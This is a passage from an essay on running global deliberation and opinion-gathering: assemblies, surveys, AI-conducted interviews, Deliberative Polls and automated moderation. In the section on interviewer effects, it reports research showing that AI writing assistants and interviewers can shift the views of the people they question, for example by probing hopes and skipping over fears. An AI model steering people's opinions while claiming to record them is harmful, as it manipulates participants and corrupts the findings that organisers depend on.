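The organisers presented the 22 calls at London Climate Action Week in June 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. They also hoped to influence the UN climate talks, but the next summit, in Antalya that November, ended without agreement on its main text, as Paul (2026) reported in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*. The assembly now supports Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance.

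### Open invitation

An open invitation needs no lottery or quotas and turns nobody away, but the people who come are unrepresentative, as they were at France's Great National Debate. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) matched the minutes of planning meetings in Massachusetts to the electoral roll. Compared with other voters, the people who spoke about new housing were older, more often male and much more often homeowners. Only about 15 per cent of them supported the projects.

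Despite these results, people who stay away may still want to deliberate. Neblo and colleagues, in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010), asked Americans whether they would join a discussion with their member of Congress. Younger people, people on lower incomes and members of ethnic minorities were more willing than the people who dominate ordinary politics. Many people who avoid planning meetings might therefore accept a personal invitation to a discussion they expected to be worthwhile.

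The worldwide assemblies have used open invitation as a supplement. According to Participedia, independent groups around the world ran their own community assemblies with a standard toolkit in 2021, and the results went into the final report. This lets far more people take part, but organisers should keep the two sets of results apart because they are useful for different things. A lottery-chosen group can at least aim to show what people in general would think, while an open one is better at turning up arguments and experiences that nobody in the small group has. Participants don't need to be typical to contribute a good argument.

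### Invitation to all

Inviting everyone individually means that organisers have to reach each person, instead of waiting for people to come forward as they would with an open invitation. India's elections give an idea of the work involved. Under the country's rules, no voter should have to travel more than two kilometres to a polling station, so officials set up about a million of them for the 2024 election, including some in remote places for a single voter. Nearly 970 million people were entitled to vote and about 640 million did.

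A third of the electorate still stayed away, even though voting takes only minutes. Deliberation takes hours, so turnout would probably be lower and the participants again unusual. Inviting everyone therefore doesn't remove the bias of volunteering. It does remove one excuse for that bias, because people who declined a real offer are in a different position from people who never knew about it. This difference matters more for the long reflection than for a survey, because the long reflection needs people who didn't take part to accept the result.

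Organizers could also combine the methods. They could invite everyone to a short local discussion, then use a lottery with quotas to choose members of a longer one from everyone invited. The lottery would then have a list to draw from, which it now lacks in much of the world, and selection would depend less on whom the hosts know.

### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a mini-public's conclusions should not bind everyone else, even if the lottery that chose its members worked perfectly. A mini-public claims to speak for the people because it resembles them. But its members study the question so that some of them will change their minds, and once they do, the group no longer resembles the people on that question. In Fishkin's Japanese poll, where most supporters of the pension reform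 turned against it, only the figure from before the discussion describes the public.

A citizen who still favours the reform must then accept a decision by people they didn't choose, can't remove and haven't heard. Lafont calls this blind deference, and thinks it is incompatible with self-government even when the decision is good.

Fishkin answers that the final figure shows what the public would think if it had the chance to consider the matter properly, and that this deserves weight. It deserves weight as advice, but people who would have changed their minds have not done so, and some people would have stayed in the minority whatever they heard.

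Other defenders reply that people already defer all the time, as they do to juries and parliaments. Lafont responds that voters can at least pick a party they agree with and vote it out later. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggested in 2012 that deference need not be blind. Someone who has no time to study a question can reasonably trust a group of ordinary people who did study it and had nothing to gain from the answer, just as people trust a well-informed friend.

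There is some evidence that voters do this. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia, drawn mainly by lot, recommended a new voting system, and 57.7 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60 per cent required. Fred Cutler and colleagues found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, in part because they saw its members as people like themselves. By the second referendum, in 2009, memory of the assembly had faded and support fell to 39 per cent, which suggests that this kind of trust has to be renewed.

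Lafont still sees uses for mini-publics. They could challenge a majority that has ignored a minority's case, or warn the public about a question it has neglected. These uses start a wider discussion instead of replacing it.

Letting 105 people decide for humanity would be odd, especially on an irreversible question, where no later election could undo a mistake. British Columbia put its assembly's proposal to a referendum, so everyone else could reject it, but the world has no such procedure. A global assembly can still be useful by publishing its reasons, including those of members who were outvoted, and asking other groups to test them.

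### Reaching people who are offline

An estimated 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world, use the internet, according to ITU (2026), the UN agency for telecommunications. The remaining 2 billion differ from internet users in where they live and how old they are. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. The share online is 82 per cent in cities and 63 per cent in rural areas, and 86 per cent among people aged 15 to 24 and 74 per cent among everyone else.

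Worldwide, 79 per cent of men and 74 per cent of women are online, which leaves roughly 200 million more women than men offline. Reserving half the seats in an online assembly for women can hide this gap, but the women seated will still be those with internet access, who are more likely than women who are offline to live in cities and have money.

Most of the roughly 2 billion people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. About 97 per cent of the world's population is covered by at least 3G, which leaves about 250 million people without it. Even if all of them are offline, the other 1.75 billion have coverage but lack a device, money, skills or a reason to go online. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 per cent of average income per head, against 1.2 per cent worldwide.

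Ordinary phone calls would reach more people than the internet. In low-income countries, 57 per cent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, a much larger share than use the internet. Calls also work for people who can't read, including about 740 million adults by UNESCO's count, nearly two thirds of them women. CGNet Swara, a service that began in rural central India in 2010, shows how a discussion can run by phone. People call a number and record a message, a moderator checks it, and others call to listen. This is slow, and callers can't skim messages as they could skim text. If a woman has to borrow her husband's phone, he may also listen to the call.

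The Global Assembly instead relied on hosts to help members take part. Hosts lent tablets and microphones and kept their offices open at night. One sent live translations by WhatsApp, and another bought a new outfit for a member who felt badly dressed for the camera. A member in South Asia said the host would connect everything, "and I just open my mouth to talk". Some members travelled to another town for a stable connection or borrowed a generator.

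Hosts made participation possible for people whom no app would have reached. They also had a lot of power over these members, since the same organisation might recruit a member, interpret for them and hand over their pay. Curato and colleagues recorded isolated cases in which members didn't receive their money, and found that the quality of translation varied, so some members may not have been able to express their views fully. It would be safer to pay members directly where the banking system allows it, hire interpreters separately and give members someone other than the host to complain to.

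The evaluators also advised using simple technology. Many members joined by phone and struggled with Miro, an online whiteboard, so some groups switched to simpler visuals. Facilitators spent much of their time having people read the information booklet aloud, which was a poor use of live meetings when a third of the members had little or no schooling. Recordings in the members' own languages would have served them better.

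Hosts could work on a larger scale if each served many people. If each host helped 500 people a year take part once, 4 million hosts could reach all 2 billion people who are offline in one year. That is a large workforce, but India alone has about a million community health workers who visit people at home.

### Reaching people in their own language

People speak about 7,000 languages. Google's live translation service covers only about 1 per cent of them, though these include the most widely spoken. Many people who speak a small language also speak a bigger one, but they may be less fluent in it, especially if they have had little schooling.

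Speech recognition is spreading quickly. In November 2025 Meta released a system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. For 78 per cent of them, it gets fewer than one character in ten wrong. An error rate of one in ten would still put a mistake in about 41 per cent of five-letter words, if the errors were spread evenly. A language model can often guess the intended word in English because it was trained on so much English text. It has much less training text for a language with few written texts, and its wrong guesses will look as fluent as its right ones.

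Small languages can also cost more to process. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. This is a minor problem now, because even at 15 times the tokens, a small model could process an hour of one person's talk for 1.5 cents.

Accuracy matters far more, and average scores can hide poor results in some languages. Organisers should have the system read its summary back to speakers in their own language and ask whether it is right. They should publish the share of summaries corrected in each language. If speakers of Gondi correct their summaries five times as often as speakers of Spanish, the system is failing to convey their views, however many of them took part. People will sometimes approve a bad summary out of politeness, so a human interpreter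 should also check a sample.

### People who cannot speak freely

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates political systems with the help of thousands of experts, put 72 per cent of the world's population under autocracy in 2024. Its *Democracy Report 2025* classes India as an "electoral autocracy", a country whose elections lack the freedom needed to be fully fair. India's government rejects that label. If India were not counted as an autocracy, the share would be about 54 per cent. The report also found that freedom of expression was getting worse in 44 countries.

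The Global Assembly had 18 members in China. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event online, and some regional coordinators took legal advice because official approval for such activities can take a year or more. A government that dislikes the question can refuse permission, or allow the event and make sure that people it approves of attend.

People who attend may still not say what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, whether from the police or their neighbours. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that this can keep an unpopular system in place for decades and then let it collapse suddenly, as communism did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

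The mechanism depends on how many others must speak out before each person dares to. Imagine ten people who all privately oppose a regime. The first will protest alone, the second and third each need two others to have protested already, the fourth needs three, and so on. Only the first person protests, and the regime looks secure. If the second becomes slightly braver and needs just one other, they join. The third then has the two they need, and soon all ten are protesting. Nobody's opinion of the regime has changed, but a listening system that recorded public statements would have measured 10 per cent opposition one day and 100 per cent the next.

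Anonymity helps people state an opinion they already hold. One method is the list experiment, in which researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one. Each person says only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.2, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has revealed their own answer. When Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) asked people in China directly, more than 90 per cent said they supported the Communist Party. In their list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 per cent, and the true figure could be lower still if some people distrusted even this method.

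A list experiment collects a number, but deliberation needs reasons, which are harder to make anonymous. A farmer who explains how officials took the family's land has identified the family to anyone who knows the district. In the Global Assembly's small groups, a member's host, interpreter, facilitator and notetaker could all be listening. It would be safer for participants to write under pseudonyms and have software reword their contributions before others see them, but they would have to trust whoever ran the software. Organisers would also need a way to know that each pseudonym belongs to one real person (proof of personhood) without creating a list of names that a government could seize.

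Anonymity can't supply arguments that people have never heard. Kuran points out that when everyone hides their doubts, others can't learn from them, and over time people may stop having those doubts. Someone who grew up under censorship can give a sincere answer that freer discussion would have changed. Free societies have the same problem with their own taboos. The remedy is to let people hear the missing arguments, which a censor will try to prevent.

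Organisers could leave out countries where people can't speak freely, but that would exclude most of humanity. Exiles can say what people still in those countries dare not, but they may differ from those who stayed. It would be better to invite everyone who can safely be invited, hold all votes by secret ballot, and compare the results with what people said aloud. If participants praise a proposal in public but vote it down in secret, that is preference falsification, and organisers should rely on the ballot.

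## Asking people what they think: surveys, open questions and AI interviews

A secret ballot can show how many people support a proposal, but not why they support it or what they would have proposed themselves. To learn more, organisers can run surveys with fixed answers, ask open questions, or hold interviews, which a language model can now conduct.

### One question, three ways of asking it

In 2020 a worldwide United Nations survey asked whether people would be better or worse off in 2045. Suppose a farmer in a dry district gets this question on a form and ticks "better off". If the form had a blank space instead of boxes, she might write "Better, because girls go to school now". An interviewer could then ask who will be better off. She might reply that her daughters will find work in the city, but that anyone who stays in the village will run out of water.

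An organiser who saw only the tick would count her as an optimist. The written answer adds her reason, and the interview shows that she expects her own village to decline.

Tick-box questions are still useful. Everyone chooses from the same list, so organisers can count the answers at once and compare them across countries and years. But the list influences what people choose. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked some voters which of five issues had mattered most to them, and 58 per cent chose the economy. When it asked other voters without giving a list, only 35 per cent named the economy, and 43 per cent named something that wasn't among the five.

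Survey results also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. Without that answer, many of the 37 per cent would have had to choose one of the other two.

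Open questions let people answer without choosing from a list, but people often write only a few words, and someone has to sort the answers before they can be counted. Follow-up questions can draw out more detail. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao et al., 2020) compared two ways of asking about 600 people the same open questions. Half answered on an ordinary web form, and half answered through a chatbot that asked for more detail. The chatbot got clearer and more specific answers, even though it was much cruder than today's language models.

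### Millions of volunteers

Between 2013 and 2015, the UN's My World survey asked people to pick six of sixteen priorities for the development goals that governments were negotiating. More than 9 million people answered, many on paper ballots that volunteers collected. They chose a good education most often and action on climate change least often.

For its 75th anniversary in 2020, the UN ran a broader consultation called UN75. More than 1.5 million people in 195 countries took part, including those who joined group discussions, according to its final report, *Shaping Our Future Together*. UNDP, the UN's development agency, counts 1.3 million answers to the survey, which asked about priorities after the pandemic, hopes for the next 25 years and cooperation between countries. Devex reported that 49 per cent of respondents expected people to be better off in 2045 and 32 per cent expected them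 to be worse off.

Anyone could answer either survey, so the percentages describe the people who chose to, and even 1.3 million answers don't remove the bias this creates. If the world were evenly split between optimists and pessimists about 2045, but optimists were one and a half times as likely to respond, the survey would show 60 per cent optimism. A random sample of just 100 people would come closer to the true figure about 95 per cent of the time.

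The UN also commissioned independent polling of 50,000 people in 50 countries, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020). Running a poll alongside an open survey is a good way to make the survey's results usable, because wherever the two ask the same question, the difference between the results shows how unusual the survey's volunteers are.

### From game adverts to random phone calls

The first edition of UNDP's Peoples' Climate Vote, in 2021, reached 1.2 million people in 50 countries through adverts in mobile games, according to UNDP's *Learn more about the vote*. For the second, in 2024, interviewers spoke to far fewer people, 73,765, in 77 countries that hold 87 per cent of the world's population. They dialled random mobile numbers and asked 15 questions in 87 languages, with quotas for age, gender and education. GeoPoll, which ran the 2024 survey, made 1.9 million calls to get those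 interviews.

The second edition had about a sixteenth as many participants but supports much stronger claims, because people didn't have to be playing a game or be able to read to take part. The University of Oxford (2024), UNDP's partner on the survey, reported that 80 per cent wanted their government to take stronger action on climate change, and 86 per cent wanted countries to set aside their differences and work together on it.

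The survey's main weakness is its response rate, which UNDP's *How the Vote Works* gives as 6.8 per cent. People who care about the climate may be more willing to stay on the line. But even if supporters of stronger action were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, true support would still be 67 per cent. They would have to be four times as likely for an even split to show up as 80 per cent support. The majority is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

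The data is weaker in Barbados, the Solomon Islands, Papua New Guinea and Vanuatu, where too few people from certain age or education groups answered. These are among the countries that rising seas and storms threaten most.

Climate action came last in My World and won 80 per cent support in the Climate Vote, but both results could be right. In My World, a vote for climate action used up one of six choices that could have gone to schools or clean water, whereas the Climate Vote let people ask for more climate action without giving anything up. A worldwide deliberation would mostly concern trade-offs, so questions that leave them out would be a poor guide.

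### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, ran a smaller survey about every two months in 2025, each time asking roughly 1,000 people in more than 50 countries about AI. Participants come from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, software that collects written answers and lets people react to one another's, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*.

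The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls this "a representative sample of the globe". Hadfield (2026) tested that description in *The Global Representativeness Index*. The critical result is more credible because Hadfield works for the project.

The index compares each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the world, q:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

A perfect match scores 1. If half the world's people were rural but only a tenth of the sample was, the score would be 0.6. Organisers could correct the imbalance by giving each rural participant nine times the weight of each non-rural one. In a sample of 1,000, though, the 100 rural people's answers would then make up half the result, and the whole sample would be only as precise as a random sample of 360 (1,000 ÷ (0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9)).

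The seventh round, the last that Hadfield analysed, had 1,022 participants in 65 countries. It scored 0.996 for gender but 0.33 for country, gender and age combined, where even an ideal sample of 1,000 would reach only about 0.79. After correction, its results were only as precise as those from a random sample of 188 people, which raises the margin of error from ±3 points to ±7. Correcting for the shortage of rural people reduces precision further, leaving an average round equivalent to a sample of about 96, with a margin of ±10.

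Weighting cannot add the views of people who are offline. The index reports that 67 per cent of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly. Only 76 per cent of the world is online, so for that to be true of the world's population, about 88 per cent of internet users would have to use AI this way. The figure is believable only as a description of people who join online panels.

The headlines can also overstate what respondents agreed with. The index reports that 58 per cent of people "trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives". The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that the same percentage agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local representatives. Someone could agree with that out of contempt for local politicians, without trusting a chatbot very much. A follow-up question would have distinguished contempt for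 politicians from trust in chatbots.

### 80,000 interviews in a week

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview about AI. Within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The largest earlier studies of this kind that Anthropic could find had about 60,000 participants each.

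Claude asked everyone the same main questions, such as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and chose follow-up questions based on each person's answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories, and researchers reviewed the findings. Anthropic had first tried the method on 1,250 professionals.

The follow-up questions brought out goals that a form offering "productivity" as an option would have missed. Many people began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, they talked about their families and free time. One office worker in Colombia wanted to be more efficient and turned out to value an afternoon of cooking with their mother.

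The most common concerns were that AI is unreliable (27 per cent), that it threatens jobs and the economy (22 per cent) and that it reduces human autonomy (22 per cent). Only 6.7 per cent brought up existential risk, though others may have been concerned about it too, since open questions record only what comes to mind. Fixed questions also pick up worries that people wouldn't mention unprompted. Neither kind of question measures how much people would give up to reduce the risk.

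The sample is far from representative. About 29 per cent of the interviews came from North America, which has about 5 per cent of the world's people, and about 2.5 per cent came from Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 per cent. Everyone interviewed already used Claude. Claude rated 67 per cent of the interviews as positive about AI overall, and at least 60 per cent in every country. That includes the United States, where only 9 per cent of Pew's respondents were more excited than concerned about AI.

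The two studies used different measures as well as different samples. Someone with mixed feelings could choose Pew's middle answer, while Claude might rate the same person's interview as slightly positive. Adding Pew's question to the end of each interview would show how much of the gap comes from the measures and how much from the samples.

The differences between regions look more reliable. Anthropic found more optimism in Africa, South America and much of Asia than in Europe or the United States. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries that also found high levels of worry in the West. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of those countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Gallup deliberately included people who had heard of AI but never used it,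 and tested its questions beforehand on 48 people in four countries.

Anthropic's interviews asked about hopes first and then about developments that would go against them. This order may have encouraged people to describe AI as a mixture of good and bad. Anthropic replies that the order would have affected every topic about equally, whereas the link between hope and fear was much stronger for some topics than for others. That is weak evidence, because the order could easily affect some topics more. Asking a random half of the participants about their fears first would show whether the order made a difference.

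| Exercise | People and countries | Recruitment | Whom the percentages describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| My World, 2013–15 | Over 9 million, worldwide | Open to all | Volunteers |
| UN75 survey, 2020 | 1.3 million in 193 | Open to all | Volunteers |
| Climate Vote, 2021 | 1.2 million in 50 | Adverts in mobile games | Players who responded |
| Climate Vote, 2024 | 73,765 in 77 | Random calls, with quotas | Mobile owners willing to talk |
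| Global Dialogues, round 7 | 1,022 in 65 | Online panel | Panel members |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 80,508 in 159 | Invitation to all Claude users | Claude users who accepted |

### A social network as a map of opinion

An organiser chose the subject in each of these exercises. Tang complained that polls cover only topics somebody else has picked. *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square* (2022) proposed a way for Twitter, now X, to find subjects in what its users were already discussing.

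A language model would track the topics discussed in a particular place and suggest one to randomly chosen users. If enough of them voted for it, a consultation would begin. The network would invite a random sample of local users, balanced to match the area's population. It would add separate groups of experts, officials and people affected by the issue, and let anyone else join. Participants would write short statements and vote on one another's. After a fixed period, the network would publish the statements, ranked by how widely people from different opinion groups supported them.

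Keeping the groups separate is the best part of the design. A journalist could report what the random sample agreed on, what the experts thought and how the mayor replied, without mixing these up with the views of whoever happened to join.

But a random sample of a network's users is not a random sample of the public. Balancing it by age and sex would not remove other differences between people who use Twitter and people who don't. The proposal's claim that officials "cannot refuse these results, because the results are public" is also too optimistic. Legislators can ignore well-known public opinion for years, as they have in the United States on background checks for gun buyers.

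Twitter already had a system, then called Birdwatch and now Community Notes, that shows users' corrections to misleading posts when people who usually disagree rate the corrections as helpful. In 2025 X began testing a similar method to mark ordinary posts liked by people with opposing views. The test covers one part of the proposal but doesn't include the sampling or the reports to officials.

### Listening through AI companies

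In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a 2026 essay in Noema magazine, Landemore suggests using chatbots instead. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly as many. In a single week, the companies could therefore ask hundreds of millions of people the same questions, such as what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People would then correct or replace the draft through live online discussions and, later, citizens' assemblies and referendums.

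To learn its users' average opinion, a company could ask 10,000 of them at random, with a margin of error of ±1 point. Asking every user would also give each of them a chance to speak, and could turn up arguments that only one person in a million would make. Even then, the company wouldn't hear from people who don't use chatbots, including some who have been harmed by them or refuse to use them on principle. A phone survey with the same questions would cost little by comparison and show how far non-users' views differ from users'.

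Landemore accepts that the sample would be unrepresentative, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations amended them instead of throwing them out. This is a reasonable defence of a draft that people can change, but it would not justify an irreversible decision, because the people left out could not correct it.

Another difficulty is that models' answers favour some values over others. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. AI companies would also control the questions and the drafting. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15 per cent of Americans said they trust these companies to make decisions about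 how AI is developed and used.

### What repeated asking adds

A single survey shows opinion at one moment, perhaps just after a scandal or a disaster. Repeating it shows whether the opinion lasts. This matters for the long reflection, which is supposed to produce conclusions that people would still endorse much later.

Questioning the same panel of people repeatedly reveals more than drawing a new sample each time. If support for a policy stays at 50 per cent, nobody may have changed their mind, or a fifth of the population may have moved in each direction. Researchers need to question the same people again to tell which happened, and they can then ask those who changed their minds what persuaded them. Participants can also correct earlier answers that an interviewer misunderstood. The Collective Intelligence Project planned to add such panels in 2026, and Anthropic says it may analyse a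 person's repeated interviews together to see how their views change. Linking interviews this way makes it harder to protect people who can't speak freely.

Repeated surveys could also give early warning, for example that people in one region are losing confidence in the process. But small changes are often noise. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, slightly more people in each of three successive rounds in 2025 agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. Even with 1,000 randomly chosen people in each round, a change between two rounds would have a margin of error of ±4.4 points. After correction, an average round is equivalent to a random sample of about 189 people, which widens the margin to ±10 points, so a slight rise is almost no evidence of a real change.

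To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of three percentage points, organisers would need about 4,400 randomly chosen people per round. They would also need to allow for false alarms, because at the usual 95 per cent standard about five in every 100 questions would appear to show a change even if no opinions had changed.

### Fatigue and drop-out

People get tired of answering questions. In an experiment by Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), fewer people started an online survey when they expected it to take longer, and those who started gave quicker, shorter and more uniform answers towards the end. Tired participants in an AI interview can also save effort by agreeing with whatever the model suggests.

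People also drop out, and a monthly panel that loses 10 per cent of its members each time has only 28 per cent left after a year. Those who stay probably care more about the subject, and the monthly questions may have made them think about it more than other people do. Organisers can measure both effects by asking a group of newcomers the same questions. If the newcomers answer differently, the panel no longer represents the people it came from.

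The best way to reduce fatigue is to ask each person less often. If everyone on Earth gave one hour every ten years, about 67 million people would speak each month, far more than anyone needs to measure trends. A separate panel of a few thousand people, with new members regularly replacing old ones, could track how individuals change their minds.

### Answers that the interviewer shapes

People sometimes tell a machine things they would hide from a person. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) surveyed University of Maryland graduates and checked their answers against university records. Graduates reported matters such as failed courses more honestly on a web form than to a human interviewer on the phone. People may be less honest with a machine that converses like a person, or when they worry about who will read the transcript.

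A model can also change the opinion it is used to record. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and in a survey afterwards their views moved towards that side. An interviewer can do this more subtly, for example by asking for details about a hope but moving on quickly from a fear. One student in Japan told Anthropic's interviewer that Claude seemed to be drawing the line between the two of them, and that even the answer the student had just given didn't feel like their own opinion.

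Human interviewers influence people too, but a thousand of them will influence people in different directions. If each shifted answers by five points in a random direction, the average shift would typically be less than 0.2 points. A single model that shifts answers by five points does so in every interview, and averaging over more interviews won't reduce the shift. When the company updates the model, the shift may change, which could look like a change in world opinion.

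Organisers can guard against both problems by randomly assigning participants to models from several companies. If the models get different answers from similar people, at least one of them is influencing what people say. During an update, half the participants should still talk to the old version so that organisers can compare the two. These comparisons would not reveal a bias that all the models share, so some participants should also talk to human interviewers or answer a written question with no follow-ups.

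## Letting participants hear and answer one another

In deliberation, participants can hear and answer the reasons that people would otherwise give only to an interviewer. The farmer who expects her village to run out of water can tell an interviewer why, but the people who ticked "better off" will never hear her. If they met, they might tell her about a planned canal, or admit that they had thought only of the cities.

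### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in a Dallas hotel discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, was one of Fishkin's Deliberative Polls. Participants met in groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own views. They went through the arguments for and against each proposal and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, they privately rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part.

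Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, concentrate on the 26 proposals that divided Republicans and Democrats most sharply. These were some of the largest changes:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
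| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The parties ended up closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. For 20 of them, the change was statistically significant compared with the control group, which hardly moved. The gap between the parties grew slightly on the Green New Deal, a plan for major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy.

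Participants also came to dislike their opponents less. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Both were still far below the roughly 70 that people gave their own party.

Balanced information alone probably can't explain these changes. In earlier Deliberative Polls that tested the parts separately, people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. But the weekend also included experts, shared meals and media attention, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The control group is also an imperfect match, because its members never had to agree to give up a weekend and travel to Dallas.

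### What remained a year later

Most of the changes in opinion didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single left-right score. By July 2020, ten months after the event, participants had moved so far back towards their original scores that comparing them with the control group no longer showed an effect. Their warmer feelings towards the other party had also mostly faded within a year, according to PolicyEd, a Hoover Institution educational site.

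Political engagement lasted longer. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group did, and were more likely to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. In voting intentions, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". That could explain why more people would vote, but it is less clear why so many more would choose Biden when their policy views had largely returned to where they started.

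Fishkin and colleagues don't see the fading as a failure, because a consultation is meant to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. The long reflection, though, needs conclusions that last. The views may have faded because participants forgot the reasons that had persuaded them, or because the atmosphere of the weekend had moved them more than the reasons did. Organisers could find out by reminding participants of the arguments a year later and surveying them again. If people returned to the views they had reached in Dallas, the reasons had probably convinced them.

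### How an automated moderator runs a discussion

The Dallas event needed flights, hotel rooms and a trained moderator for every group. Stanford's online platform, whose moderator Landemore compared to a smart clock, needs none of these. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, according to Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. The three helped build the platform, and describe how it works. A typical Deliberative Poll on it runs as follows:

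1. Participants fill in a questionnaire and receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
2. As people log in, the software assigns them at random to video rooms of 8 to 15. They watch instructions and introduce themselves.
3. A recording introduces the first proposal, and the screen shows the main arguments on each side.
4. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. Others can interrupt for 15 seconds, for example to say that the sound has failed.
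5. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole room. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which may mention the argument the group has discussed least.
6. Any participant can call a vote on moving to the next proposal. The group moves on if more than half of those who answer agree, with a minimum of two. If a discussion runs 20 per cent over its time, the software ends it.
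7. In the last 15 minutes, each person writes a question for the experts. The group ranks the questions, improves them and chooses two.
8. The software groups similar questions from all the rooms, and a panel of experts answers a selection of them within minutes.
9. After the final session, participants fill in the questionnaire again. They never have to agree on anything.

If the software detects abuse, it prompts the other people in the room for their view and passes the case to a human supervisor. It doesn't summarise the discussion, express opinions or correct false claims, which can therefore go unchallenged unless another participant or an expert notices them.

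Each person gets little time to speak. An hour-long session leaves about 40 minutes for discussion after the software gives its instructions and the group prepares its questions. In a room of eleven, that is about five turns each.

Even so, people change their minds. In 2021 the platform hosted a Deliberative Poll on climate and energy, with 962 Americans in 104 groups and a control group of 661. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), found significant changes, compared with the control group, on 22 of the 27 questions that most divided the parties. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats became more supportive of new kinds of nuclear power plant.

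A trial in Finland tested the need for a human moderator more directly. Researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, meet by video with one, or use the Stanford platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, which used audio only, mostly confirmed this under harder technical conditions. A human moderator therefore seems unnecessary for changing minds. Gelauff and colleagues accept that the platform has not reproduced coffee breaks and shared meals, where participants get to know one another.

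### Meta's Community Forums

The test closest to world scale took place in December 2022, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, used the platform to ask how it should deal with bullying in its virtual-reality spaces. More than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries took part in 23 languages, and a control group of similar size answered the same questions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 per cent. Participants were less keen on severe penalties, with 43 per cent wanting to remove spaces with repeated bullying, up from 39 per cent. Scores on nine factual questions rose by about ten percentage points, and 75 per cent of participants said they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves.

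Meta says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that it thinks its forum was the largest single deliberative exercise ever. World Wide Views was larger in 2015, but it consisted of separate national meetings with human moderators. Meta's forum is the largest that Gelauff and colleagues list for their platform.

Online participants were much more likely to leave early than people in Dallas, where all but three of the 526 finished. Gelauff and colleagues count 7,863 people who entered the assignment process for at least one of Meta's rooms. They spent an average of 2.4 of the five scheduled hours there. Nearly a fifth of them are missing from the published results, which cover only people who completed both questionnaires. Those who stayed may have been the people who found the discussions most worthwhile.

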